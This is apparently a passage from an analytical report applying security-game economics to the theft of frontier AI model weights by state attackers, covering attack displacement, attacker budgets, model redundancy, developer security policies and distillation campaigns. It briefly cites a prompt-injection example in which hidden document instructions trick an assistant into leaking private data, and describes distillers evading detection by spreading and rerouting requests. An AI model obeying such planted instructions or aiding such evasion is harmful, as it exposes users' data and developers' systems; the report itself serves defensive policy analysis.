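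A's benefit of 50 divides in the same way. Hardening would have reduced A's expected loss by 30 even if the state had kept attacking it, and A avoids the other 20 because the state no longer attacks it. Shavell's distinction between visible and hidden precautions therefore applies to developers, as does the conclusion that private spending can be too high or too low.

Shavell's account of society's interest does not carry over to the theft of model weights. Shavell treats theft as a transfer, in which the thief gains what the victim loses, so the only waste is the cost of precautions and the thieves' effort. The socially best level of protection is therefore lower than the level victims would choose together. Stealing weights leaves the owner's copy intact, so the same method could count a theft as a net benefit to the world. Few people would accept that for a model that can help build weapons.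 Clotfelter avoids this result by treating the victims' welfare as society's interest, but still omits the harm to third parties.

The assumption of many identical households also fails here. There are few developers and their models differ, so A alone can reduce the state's best gain by 10, whereas no single household in Shavell's model can reduce a thief's best gain.

The size of A's loss matters even more, and 100 may be far too high, since A still has its model after a theft. If A lost only 10 from a theft, hardening would be worth 5 to A, while the expected harm to third parties would fall by 20, from 50 to 30. A would then have too little reason to harden, even though doing so could divert the attacker to B. This could help explain why the leading developers remain exposed to state hackers, whereas displacement alone would suggest that they spend too much on visible defences.

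*Private Security* (Koo and Png, 1994) examines when extra protection diverts criminals and when it deters them. It finds diversion more likely when the property is more valuable and when criminals can find other victims more easily. Both conditions fit frontier models, which are extremely valuable and come from well-known developers. A state still needs to find out how well each developer defends itself.

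### The same protection, spread more evenly

After A hardens, total coverage rises from 1.4 to 1.7 units, but the state can still gain 40. A planner could hold that gain to 37.6 with only the original 1.4 units by distributing them to even out the state's gains across developers.

If the planner could divide all 1.7 units of coverage so that the state's gain, *u*, was the same at every developer, then 3 − 0.0425*u* = 1.7. The gain would be 30.6, with coverage of 0.69 at A, 0.62 at B and 0.39 at C. This division would deter a state with an opportunity cost of 35, but the same total coverage with all the extra at A would not.

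Almost all of this improvement is possible without reducing anyone's protection. If C keeps its coverage of 0.4 and the new 0.3 units are split between A and B so that the two are equally attractive to the state, A gets 0.19, B gets 0.11, and the state's best gain falls to 31.1. That is a drop of nearly 19, compared with 10 if A gets all the new units.

But A would be paying for part of B's security. A gets more from spending the whole amount on its own security, as long as the state then attacks another developer.

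### What developers say about acting alone

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem and said that one developer's measures lose much of their social value unless the rest of the field adopts them. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability but likewise describes these recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the entire field follows them.

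Google's reasoning is close to the bound derived above. It may lower the security it recommends for a model if other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker protection, since extra security would then add little. For a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, Google recommends security at about RAND's SL4 but insists that the whole field must adopt it. For models that greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends only SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google acknowledges that states might want such models, but it expects society to adapt and thinks that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

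Google's argument is correct for one developer acting alone, but it would be a poor rule for every developer to follow. Suppose that three developers have identical models, each worth 100 to the state, and that an attack on any of them succeeds with probability 0.5. If one or two developers cut this to 0.2, the state's expected gain stays at 50 because it can attack one that hasn't. If all three do, the gain falls to 20. Each company would be right that acting alone achieves nothing, but together they could reduce the state's gain by 60%.

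One of Google's tests for adequate security carries this risk. Under this test, Google can accept a model's security if it at least matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities. Three companies that all relied on this test could stay at 0.5 indefinitely. Google says that the field should move together, but the test gives no company a reason to harden first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) also describes a collective-action problem, but one that comes from competition between developers rather than from attackers switching targets. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. This problem would exist even if no state ever tried to steal a model.

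Both arguments apply at the higher security levels, which are expensive enough to slow a developer down. Anthropic thinks that security roughly equal to SL4 would probably be necessary for models that can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. It recommends this for the industry but says that it cannot commit to it alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, some of Anthropic's industry recommendations were unilateral commitments in the previous policy. Anthropic still promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain its existing filters, access controls and security measures for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

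Anthropic has a check on the argument that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on that argument, its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also been willing to act first, delaying its next frontier model by six weeks in November 2026 to work on new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

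### Is it pointless for one developer to harden?

The claim that it is pointless for one developer to harden alone is stronger than what either company claims. It is true in the game with three identical models, but it depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful.

The total expected loss can stay the same when one developer hardens, but this depends on the models being equally valuable. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) begins with a game in which every target has the same value and the attacker strikes the least protected one, choosing at random if several tie. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each have a model worth 100 to both the developer and the state, and an attack on any of them has a 0.5 chance of success. Each developer's expected loss is about 16.7. If A hardens, its expected loss drops to zero and those of B and C rise to 25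 each, because the state now chooses between B and C. The total is 50 before and after.

The result changes quickly once one model is ahead. If the state valued A's model at 160 instead of 100, with B and C as in the main example, its gain from attacking A would be 80. Hardening A to 0.2 would reduce this gain to 32, so the state would attack B instead and gain 40. Total theft would fall by 40 out of a possible 48, a displacement share of one sixth. Security at a developer with a clear lead therefore reduces total theft much more than security at one of several near-equals, if the state sees the lead in the same way.

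The claim also assumes that the state has only one attack. A state with three attacks would strike all three developers whether or not A hardened, so A's hardening would save the full 30. Hardening displaces an attack only if the attacker has been leaving some developers alone and can switch to them.

Displacement also depends on whether the state can see that A has hardened. Suppose A hardens in secret. The state attacks A expecting to gain 50, but its true expected gain is only 20, and the expected number of thefts falls to 0.2. This is better for everyone except A, which saves 30 instead of the 50 it would have saved by driving the state away. A therefore has an incentive to advertise its defences, even though this raises the state's expected gain from 20 to 40. Shavell describes the same incentive for a car owner to put a sticker on the window saying that the car has an alarm. A state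 that attacks repeatedly would presumably discover the hardening, so secrecy may only delay displacement.

Finally, attacking another developer must be the state's best remaining option. If its opportunity cost is between 40 and 50, A's hardening alone is enough to stop it from attacking. How likely this is depends on how badly the state wants a model. An intelligence agency ordered to obtain one will probably keep trying, but an agency choosing among many kinds of secrets may well pursue something else.

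Some evidence from ordinary crime suggests that attackers do not always move to another target. In *Public Safety Through Private Action*, Cook and MacDonald studied 30 business improvement districts in Los Angeles, where property owners jointly pay for local services that usually include security. They estimated the social benefit of the districts' security spending at about 20 times its cost and found little sign that crime had moved elsewhere. This is a good reason not to assume full displacement in general, but it is much weaker evidence about a state. Many street criminals take whatever opportunity is in front of them, while an intelligence service can compare all the developers before it starts.

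Even where displacement is strong, A's hardening changes how much the next developer's hardening saves. In the main example, B saves nothing by hardening first, but it saves 10 if A has already hardened, because B is then the state's best target. If C follows and also cuts the chance of success to 0.2, the state's best gain falls by another 10, to 20, and its best target is A again. A's hardening would have saved 30 if the state had kept targeting A, but the total saving reaches 30 only when B and C have hardened too.

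## How the attacker's budget changes the result

A state that can launch only one attack will switch its target from A to B when A hardens. A state that can launch more may already be attacking B, in which case A's hardening has less effect on its choice of targets. How much less depends on what limits the state, which could be a fixed number of attacks, a sum of money, or the point at which more effort stops being worthwhile.

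### A fixed number of attacks

Korzhyk and colleagues extend the security game to an attacker who can strike several targets at once. The attacker's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the separate targets, a property called *additivity*. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) note in *Additive Security Games* that research on security games commonly assumes additivity, and that games without it are generally much harder to solve. For the three invented developers, additivity means that a copy of B's model is worth 80 to the state even if the state has also stolen A's. This assumption probably overstates the value of a second theft, since frontier models do many of the same things, but it isolates the effect of the budget.

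A state with *L* attacks picks the *L* developers with the highest attack gains. When one of them hardens and its attack gain falls from *F* to *H*, the displacement share is still (*S* − *H*)/(*F* − *H*), or zero if *H* is above *S*. But *S* is now the highest gain among the developers the state was not attacking. It shrinks as *L* grows, because the state is already attacking the better alternatives.

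The table shows what happens when A cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowers its attack gain from 50 to 20.

| Attacks | Targets before | Targets after | Total gain before | Total gain after | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 50 | 40 | 2/3 |
| 2 | A, B | B, C | 90 | 70 | 1/3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 120 | 90 | 0 |

With two attacks, the state keeps attacking B and moves its other attack from A to C, where it gains 30 instead of 20. With three attacks, it already attacks every developer, so it has nowhere to move the attack on A.

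This result assumes, as Korzhyk and colleagues do, that a second attack on the same developer is useless. That is reasonable only if the first attack succeeded. If a second attempt on B had its own independent 0.5 chance of success, it would add 20 to the state's expected gain, because it would matter only in the half of cases where the first attempt failed. Attacking A after it hardens also adds 20, so the state would have no reason to switch. If A hardened any further, the state would attack B twice instead.

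The number of attacks also determines which developer suffers from A's hardening. B suffers if the state has one attack, C if it has two, and no developer does if it has three. With two attacks, the expected number of thefts rises slightly, from 1 to 1.1, because C is easier to steal from than A was. With three attacks, it falls from 1.6 to 1.3.

When the attacker has a larger budget, hardening becomes worthwhile at the less attractive developers too. B and C achieve nothing by hardening alone if the attacker can make only one attack. If it can make three, B saves 24 by cutting an attack's chance of success to 0.2, and C saves 20 by doing the same. These savings add up regardless of the order in which the developers harden.

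The result depends on the number of attacks relative to the number of worthwhile targets. If there were a fourth developer with an attack gain of 25, a state with three attacks would move one to that developer when A hardened, and the displacement share would be one sixth.

### Where to put protection against several attacks

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the number of attacks changes the best defence. A defender has one patrol and two targets. An attacker with a single attack always prefers the first target, even if the patrol is there, so the patrol should guard it. An attacker with two attacks will strike both targets, so the patrol should guard the second, where it prevents a loss of 2 rather than the loss of 1 it would prevent at the first.

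The levelled defence also stops being the best one when the state can attack all three developers. A planner with 1.4 units of coverage can hold a single attack to a gain of 37.6 by making the developers equally attractive, and the same division is best against two attacks. Against three attacks, it would let the state gain about 113 in total. Covering A completely, giving the remaining 0.4 units to B and leaving C open would hold the total to 98. When the state will attack every developer anyway, making them equally attractive has no benefit, so each unit of coverage should go where it protects the most value.

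Whether the attacker can see the defences matters more when the attacker can make more than one attack but not enough to hit every target. Suppose a defender badly wants the attacker to stay away from one target, but protecting that target does little good once an attack comes. Protection there is worthwhile only if the attacker sees it and goes elsewhere. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker had two attacks instead of one, the best visible defence was much more often a poor choice against an attacker who could not see it. When there are as many attacks as targets, visibility makes no difference, because the attacker's only possible plan is to attack every target.

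### Money and targets of different cost

Measuring the budget as a number of attacks assumes that every attack costs the same. Suppose instead that attacking A costs 4, attacking B or C costs 3, and the state has 7 to spend. A then improves its security in a way that raises the cost of attacking it to 7 but leaves the chance of success at 0.5, for example by forcing the state to spend much longer inside A's network.

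| Targets | Total gain | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 7 | 10 |
| A and C | 80 | 7 | 10 |
| B and C | 70 | 6 | 6 |
| A only | 50 | 4 | 7 |

The state begins by attacking A and B. After A hardens, the state can no longer afford to attack both A and another developer, so it switches to B and C. If it had dropped A and kept the money, it would have lost 50. Attacking C recovers 30 of that, so the displacement share is three fifths.

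Suppose instead that the gain from attacking A is 100 rather than 50. The state again starts by attacking A and B, for a total gain of 140. After A hardens, the state can gain 100 by attacking A alone or 70 by attacking B and C, so it spends its whole budget on A and drops B. A has paid for hardening that makes B safe but leaves A in as much danger as before. This is a positive externality, the opposite of the earlier cases, and A has no selfish reason to pay for it. If A raised the cost of attacking it to 8, however, the state could not afford the attack and would turn to B and C.

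In economics, a price rise leads buyers to switch to other goods (the *substitution effect*) and leaves them able to buy less overall (the *income effect*). When A's gain is 50, the substitution effect is larger and C is worse off. When A's gain is 100, the state still attacks A and has no budget left to attack B.

*Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (Hausken, 2006) applies both ideas to firms under attack by hackers. In this model, a firm that invests *t* in security against an attack of size *T* keeps a fraction *t*/(*t* + *T*) of its asset. The attacker converts a fixed resource into attacks and divides them among the firms. Hausken's income effect covers anything that reduces this resource or makes it less useful. For example, a tool that guesses 16-digit passwords becomes worthless against firms that stop using such passwords.

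In one of Hausken's calculations, six identical firms each have an asset worth 4, and the attacker has a resource of 1. Without an income effect, each firm invests 0.65 and makes a profit of 2.53. If every unit the firms invest also destroys half a unit of the attacker's resource, each firm needs to invest only 0.33 to eliminate the attack, and its profit rises to 3.67.

Hausken contrasts this with an earlier model of terrorism in which protecting one target always increases attacks on the others. With a strong enough income effect, the other firms face a smaller attack. But Hausken assumes the strength of the effect instead of deriving it from how attackers work. In practice, its strength depends on whether a defence destroys something the attacker could have used elsewhere. Unlike a guard at A's door, a patch for a widely used program may do this.

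To model the substitution effect, Hausken fixes the total attack and lets the attacker divide it between two firms. If the attacker moves first, each firm's share of the attack is proportional to the value of its asset multiplied by its cost of buying protection. So if one firm's asset is worth twice as much as the other's but protection costs it half as much, the two face attacks of the same size. Hausken reports similar results when the firms move first, as defenders do in security games.

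Hausken expects a firm that invests more in security to push part of the attack onto the other firm, but the model's formula has exceptions when the firms move first. Suppose that firms A and B have equal assets, the attacker has 2 units, and A invests 1. B attracts 0.83 units of attack if it invests 0.25, 1 unit if it invests 1, and 0.67 units if it invests 4. Raising B's investment from 0.25 to 1 therefore draws some of the attack away from A. This happens because a very weak firm loses most of its asset to a small attack, so the attacker gains little by adding more.

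### Effort that the attacker chooses

A state may have no fixed budget for stealing models. It could decide how much effort each target deserves, as it would for any other intelligence operation. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) analyses such an attacker, who weighs a higher chance of success against the cost of more effort.

In the model, extra defence can either raise or lower the attacker's effort at a target. Effort rises if the extra defence makes one more unit of effort more productive, and falls if it makes that unit less productive. Under the model's assumptions, an attack's chance of success approaches zero as defence grows without limit, so the attacker's effort must eventually approach zero too.

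In one of their examples, an attack with effort *a* against defence *d* succeeds with probability *a*/(10(*a* + *d* + *c*)), where *c* is the target's existing security and each unit of effort costs 1. The attacker never attacks if success is worth no more than 10*c* to it. If success is worth between 10*c* and 40*c*, each addition to the defence reduces the attacker's effort. Above 40*c*, the attacker's effort first rises and then falls as the defence grows. The table below applies their formula with *c* = 1 and success worth 160 to the attacker.

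| Added defence | Attacker's effort | Chance of success | Chance if effort stayed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 1.6% |

The first three units of defence still reduce the chance of theft, but the attacker's extra effort cancels about a fifth of the reduction that a defender would expect. This loss is separate from displacement because no second developer is involved. The loss is most likely where the prize is large and the existing defence is weak, which fairly describes frontier developers facing states.

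Zhuang and Bier also show that displacement disappears if the attacker has no budget limit, pays the same for each unit of effort, and cares only about expected gains. A game with many targets then splits into separate games with one target each. The attacker adds effort at each target until the expected gain from another unit no longer exceeds its cost, and a change at one target has no effect on the others.

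In the running example, suppose the state can make as many attacks as it likes at a cost of 25 each. It attacks all three developers. When A hardens, the gain there falls to 20, so the state stops attacking A and continues to attack B and C as before. The total gain from theft falls by 50, from 120 to 70. It would have fallen by only 30 if the state had kept attacking A.

Displacement returns if each additional unit of effort costs the state more than the last, because dropping A then makes the next attack elsewhere cheaper. Zhuang and Bier give an example with two targets, one worth 100 to the attacker and the other 3,000, where the cost is the square of total effort. The attacker would spend 1 unit of effort on the first target if it were alone, but when both exist it spends 5 units on the second and nothing on the first. The defender can then stop protecting the first target against attack.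 A developer with a much less valuable model may be safe for the same reason, as long as the leaders remain worth attacking.

### The price of deterrence at one AI system

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) calculates how much defence it takes to make an attacker give up. Its model concerns attacks on a single AI system, such as hidden instructions in a document that trick an AI assistant into disclosing private information. The attacker and the defender race to find a weakness. An attacker who finds it first profits until the defender repairs the damage.

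The defender pays for a discovery rate *m*, which helps it win the race, and a repair rate *μ*, which shortens a successful attack. The attacker sees both and chooses its effort. It gives up entirely if

*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*,

where *v* is the value of the compromised system to the attacker per unit of time, *r* is the productivity of its effort and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort. If the attack becomes half as expensive, the product of the two defensive rates must double. When the condition fails, the probability of a compromise is 1 minus the square root of *mμc*/(*vr*). Better discovery may make the attacker try harder at first, as in Zhuang and Bier's example, but it never raises the probability of a compromise.

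Deterring the attacker may cost the defender more than it is worth. Majumdar and Chavan vary the cost of attacking in numerical experiments and calculate the defender's best investment. The defender starts with a rate of 1 for both discovery and repair.

| Cost of attacker's effort | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% |
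| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

When attacks are expensive, the initial defences are enough to deter the attacker. As the cost of an attack falls to 0.6, the defender buys more protection and still deters the attacker. Below that, deterrence is no longer worth the expense. At a cost of 0.125, the defender spends only on repair, and the expected duration of a compromise is 0.30 time units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who can invest only in discovery. Majumdar and Chavan chose the parameters for illustration, so the pattern is more informative than the thresholds.

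The part of their result that relies on repair does not apply to stolen weights. A developer can close the hole that a thief used, but it cannot take the copy back. The closest thing to a repair rate is the speed at which newer models make the stolen one obsolete, which a security team does not control. A developer would therefore have to rely almost entirely on preventing the theft, and deterrence would cost more than in the table.

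The model also gives the attacker no alternative target. In practice, an attacker who gives up on one developer's system may still attack another's, so the condition describes what one developer must do to protect itself but does not give the effect on total theft.

### What limits a state

A leading state could probably attack every frontier developer with ordinary state operations, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues call OC4 in the 2024 RAND study. Ten such operations would cost at most $100 million, a tenth of the upper limit for a single top-priority operation (OC5).

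This suggests that displacement is a smaller problem now than it would be in a better-defended industry. The leading developers designed their current defences mainly to stop criminals, so an OC4 operation may have a reasonable chance against any of them. If a state is already running one against each developer, A's hardening does not bring B or C a new attacker. If all of them later became secure enough to stop most OC4 operations, the state would need an OC5 operation for a good chance of success. It can run only a few of those, so it would have to choose among developers, and one that hardened further could push the attack onto another.

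Even a rich state is limited by its supply of skilled teams as well as by money. Skilled teams take years to build, and one that understands how AI developers store and run their models would be hard to replace. Such a team can switch from A to B and still use most of what it knows. If teams are the main constraint, the model with a fixed number of attacks fits well, and displacement is likely.

An insider is much harder to redirect, because an employee the state recruited at A has no access to B's weights. If A splits access to its model among several people, so that no single employee can copy it, the state loses its investment in that employee and has to start again elsewhere. It may still reassign the officers who recruit and manage insiders, but only after a delay.

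A state may be able to use the same previously unknown software flaw against several developers that run the same software, until one of them notices and the supplier issues a patch. Better detection at developer A could therefore cost the state a flaw it had planned to use against B and C, as in Hausken's income effect. If A's defence only makes the flaw useless at A, the state can still use it against B and C.

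Finally, a state may not want to get caught. If each operation had an independent 20% chance of exposure, three operations would carry a 49% chance that at least one was exposed. Exposure could bring sanctions and would put every developer on alert. A state that could afford to attack every developer might therefore limit itself to one or two. If A improves its detection and the state still insists on attacking A, it may drop B to keep the total risk acceptable. If the state values A less, it may instead drop A and move to C.

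### Cheaper attacks

AI could relax some of these limits. Bono (2026) says in *The Adversarial Discount* that the cost of AI-assisted attack tools has fallen dramatically. Finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, stealing passwords and moving through a network used to require scarce skills, and Bono argues that computing power can now do much of this work. The paper gives no cost data. There is better evidence that the tools have improved, such as the marked advance in offensive hacking in tests of Mythos 5, but it doesn't show what an operation against a frontier developer now costs.

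The discount in Bono's title is the loss of defensive effectiveness when an attacker uses AI to adapt to a particular defence. In Bono's model, an attacker's investment in AI makes attacks more powerful and weakens the defences already in place. Suppose a breach has a 50% chance of succeeding without AI on either side, and the defender's AI cuts this to 20%. If the attacker's AI doubles the power of the attack and halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the chance rises to 44% under Bono's formula. A defender can use the same tools to find its own flaws, but it must fix them without breaking its systems, whereas the attacker can use a flaw immediately.

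As attacks get cheaper, displacement rises and then falls. If a state has one attack and its cost falls from 45 to 35, A's hardening no longer deters the state but sends it to B. If attacks become so cheap and easy to run that the state can attack all three developers, the displacement share returns to zero. Displacement is worst between these extremes, when a second developer is worth attacking but the state has lacked the capacity to attack it.

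In the last case, a state with three attacks still gains far more after A hardens than a state with one attack, even though the displacement share is low.

Cheaper attacks also change which kind of hardening works. If the cost of every attack halves, the state with 7 to spend can attack all three developers for 5. If A hardens as before, an attack on A costs 3.5 instead of 2, which raises the total to 6.5. The state can still afford this, so A's hardening prevents no theft. If A instead cut an attack's chance of success to 0.2, it would still save the full 30. Defences that only slow an attacker down or make it spend more are therefore the most exposed to falling attack costs.

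Bono argues that private defence mostly redirects attackers, so companies spend too much on it and too little on sharing information about attacks. This argument is an informal extension of the model, and it fits poorly with Bono's premise that attacks have become cheap, because an attacker that can afford to attack every target is not redirected when one company improves its defences.

Bono does allow for states that want a particular target badly enough to persist. Better detection may make them abandon complex attacks on many parts of a company's network, but they then switch to simpler methods and keep attacking the same company. This displacement happens within one developer and would continue even if the state were already attacking all the others.

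The case for sharing information is stronger against an attacker with many targets. A state that attacks several developers at once leaves traces at each, and a pattern may be visible only to someone who can compare them. Cheap AI labour can help a state launch more attacks, but it does not make the state more willing to be caught. If developers compared what they saw, each additional attack would raise the risk of exposing the whole campaign, and a state with enough money and staff to attack every developer might again have to choose among them.

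## What each model is worth to the attacker

The earlier calculations assume that the hypothetical state values the three models at 100, 80 and 50. A real state does not publish its valuations, and an outsider's estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter. An error of that size matters because hardening A saves at most the difference in value between A and the next best target.

### Small changes in value

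The table returns to a state with one attack. It varies the value of B's model and keeps everything else the same.

| B's value to the state | Attack gain at B | Target before A hardens | Target after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | A | C | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | A | B or C | 20 |
| 80 | 40 | A | B | 10 |
| 90 | 45 | A | B | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | A or B | B | 0 |
| 120 | 60 | B | B | 0 |

When B's value is between 60 and 100, each additional unit reduces the saving from hardening A by half a unit. Below 60, the attacker's next-best target is C, with an attack gain of 30, so hardening A saves 20 whatever B's exact value. Raising B's value by a quarter, from 80 to 100, eliminates the saving even though nothing has changed at A.

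Only the ratios between the models' values affect the displacement share. If all three models were worth twice as much, A's hardening would save 20 instead of 10, but the displacement share would still be two thirds. A therefore needs to know how far ahead of its rivals the state thinks A is, but not what its model is worth to the state in money. A's lead is hard to predict because developers release new models every few months, whereas the strongest security measures may take years, so B could have overtaken A by the time A finishes hardening.

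### Duplicates and redundancy

A state that can launch several attacks may steal more than one model, so its valuation has to cover combinations. So far, the value of a combination has been the sum of its models' separate values. The models could instead be *duplicates*, in which case the state would use only the best one it had stolen, and B's model would add nothing once it had A's. They could also be *complementary*, or worth more together than that sum, for example if one model were good at finding software flaws, another at biology, and the state had a project that needed both. For most purposes, frontier models are probably closer to duplicates.

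The next table shows what a state with three attacks can expect if the models are duplicates and each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Best model the state obtains | Probability before A hardens | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A's, worth 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B's, worth 80 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C's, worth 50 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| **Expected value** | **77.5** | **64** |

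The state attacks all three developers before and after A hardens, so there is no displacement. Yet A's hardening saves only 13.5, compared with the 30 it would save if the models' values were additive. The chance that the state steals at least one model falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

The rest of the saving disappears because of *redundancy*, meaning that the state often has a substitute when the attack on A fails. With probability 0.3, A's hardening stops a theft that would otherwise have succeeded. There is then a 0.5 chance that the state has B's model and is only 20 worse off, a 0.3 chance that it has only C's and is 50 worse off, and a 0.2 chance that it has nothing and loses the full 100. The average loss is 45, so the remaining saving is 0.3 × 45 = 13.5. The state can expect to get 55 from B and C anyway, so A's model is worth only 45 more to it.

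Displacement and redundancy both reduce what A's hardening achieves, but only displacement causes an attack on B or C that would not otherwise have happened. Under redundancy, the state attacks them whether or not A hardens, so an analyst who checked only whether attacks on B and C had increased would wrongly conclude that A's hardening had lost none of its effect.

Redundancy and displacement can both reduce the benefit of hardening a developer. Suppose a state can make two attacks and starts by attacking A and B, for an expected value of 70. Hardening A would reduce that value by 30 if the models' values were additive and the state kept the same targets. Because B's model can replace A's, the reduction is only 18, so redundancy lowers the benefit by 12. The state then recovers another 3 by attacking C instead of A, which leaves a reduction of 15.

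These figures also assume that the state attacks all three developers at the same time. If attacks have even a small cost, a state that needs only one model does better to attack A first, try B only if that fails, and leave C until last. The expected values are still 77.5 before A hardens and 64 after. But hardening A now displaces attacks onto B and C, which a simultaneous attack would have targeted anyway as backups. The chance that the state attacks B rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that it attacks C rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

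Redundancy matters less as the other developers improve their security. If B and C had already cut an attack's chance of success to 0.2, the state could expect only 24 from them, and A's hardening would save 22.8 instead of 13.5.

### Complementary models

When models are complementary, one developer's hardening can protect another. Suppose the state has no use for C's model, and A's and B's are worth 180 together but nothing apart. The state gains only if both attacks succeed, which has a chance of 0.25, so its expected value is 45. After A hardens, that chance falls to 0.1 and the expected value to 18. A's hardening removes 60% of the state's expected gain, whereas it would remove a third if the models' values added up. If each attack also costs 10, the state would now spend 20 to gain 18, so it attacks neither developer. This is the opposite of displacement, because A's hardening makes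 B safer.

Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, show how badly a defender can go wrong by assuming that the values of separate targets can simply be added together. Their example is a network of 20 connected nodes. They measure its value by squaring the number of nodes in each connected part and adding the results, so the intact network is worth 400.

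| Nodes the attacker removes | Damage from each alone | Sum | True damage from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 39 | 78 | 238 |
| 3 and 4 | 75 | 150 | 142 |

Removing either node 1 or node 2 alone leaves the other 19 nodes connected, but removing both splits the network in half. Nodes 3 and 4 overlap slightly. Suppose a defender can guard only one pair at a time. If it estimates the damage from losing a pair by adding the damage from losing each node alone, it would guard nodes 3 and 4 66% of the time. Using the true damages, it should guard nodes 1 and 2 63% of the time.

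*Non-additive Security Games* (Wang, Liu and Shroff, 2016) gives a general way to value combinations. It treats each combination as an extra "virtual target", whose value is the combination's worth minus the values already counted for the single models and smaller combinations within it. If A's and B's models are duplicates, the value for that pair is 100 − 100 − 80, or −80. It is −50 for A and C, −50 for B and C, and +50 for all three together, because the pairs subtract too much. Multiplying each value by the chance that all the attacks involved succeed gives 120 for the single models, −50 for the pairs and 7.5 for the trio. The total is 77.5, as before.

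The obstacle here is estimating what each combination of stolen models is worth to a state, not computing power. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each extra target, but it is only seven for three developers and 1,023 for ten. Clanin and Bhattacharya prove that every non-additive game has a single nearest additive game, which would be easier to analyse. But in an additive game A's model is worth the same whatever else the state has stolen, so the approximation would ignore redundancy between models.

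### Alternatives to theft

A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the best model the state can get without stealing. The state can train its own, download one whose developer publishes the weights, or rely on a domestic company that has distilled a foreign model by training on its outputs.

If the alternative is worth *w* and an attack on a model worth *v* succeeds with probability *p*, the attack gain is *p*(*v* − *w*). The table applies this formula to a state that can attack only once.

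| Value of the alternative | Attack gains at A, B and C | Gain at A after hardening | Saving | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 40, 30 | 20 | 10 | 2/3 |
| 40 | 30, 20, 6 | 12 | 10 | 4/9 |
| 60 | 20, 10, 0 | 8 | 10 | 1/6 |
| 70 | 15, 5, 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 90 | 5, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

As the alternative improves, fewer developers are worth attacking, and the state has less reason to switch targets when A strengthens its security. If the alternative is worth 60, C's model adds nothing. If it is worth 70, B's model adds so little that the state keeps attacking A even after A strengthens its security.

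The cost of an attack further raises the value a model must have to be worth stealing. If an attack costs *k*, the model's value must be above *w* + *k*/*p*. With an alternative worth 60 and a cost of 12, this threshold is 84 at A and B, and only A's model exceeds it. After A hardens, the threshold at A rises to 120 and the state steals nothing. Without the alternative, the state would have moved to B, where an attack would bring in 40 at a cost of 12.

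This floor is the value of the alternative a state still has if the theft fails, whereas the opportunity cost in Bier's model is the value of what the state gives up to attack.

The cost of building an equivalent model limits what a stolen copy is worth to a state. A state that could have trained an equivalent of GPT-4 for the reported $78 million should have valued a copy at no more than that amount plus the value of the time saved. The limit is much higher for a state that lacks the chips or engineers. For that state, using published weights or distillation is a more realistic alternative to theft than building its own model.

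### What distillation suggests about valuations

Distillation has left more public evidence than theft. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens of output from American models since at least late 2024. They also say that distillation is the core of these firms' development strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

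All six firms drew on Anthropic's Claude models and on those of at least one other American developer. DeepSeek and Moonshot drew on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the firms tried to extract the best capabilities and proprietary features of each model. DeepSeek's targets included legal work and reasoning, Moonshot's included mathematics, and Alibaba's included customer service dialogue.

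Some details are doubtful. The agencies place DeepSeek's extraction between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The broader pattern does not depend on those two entries.

The pattern suggests that the models are not perfect duplicates, since a firm would have little reason to collect outputs from the others if only the best model mattered. But there are other explanations. The agencies also say that the firms spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection, and that some of their systems switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. A second source of outputs is also cheap, so a firm may use it even if it adds little.

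The evidence on how a state would value stolen weights is even weaker. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but this doesn't show that it chose the targets. A firm that wants to sell a product may also look for different abilities than a state that wants to break into networks.

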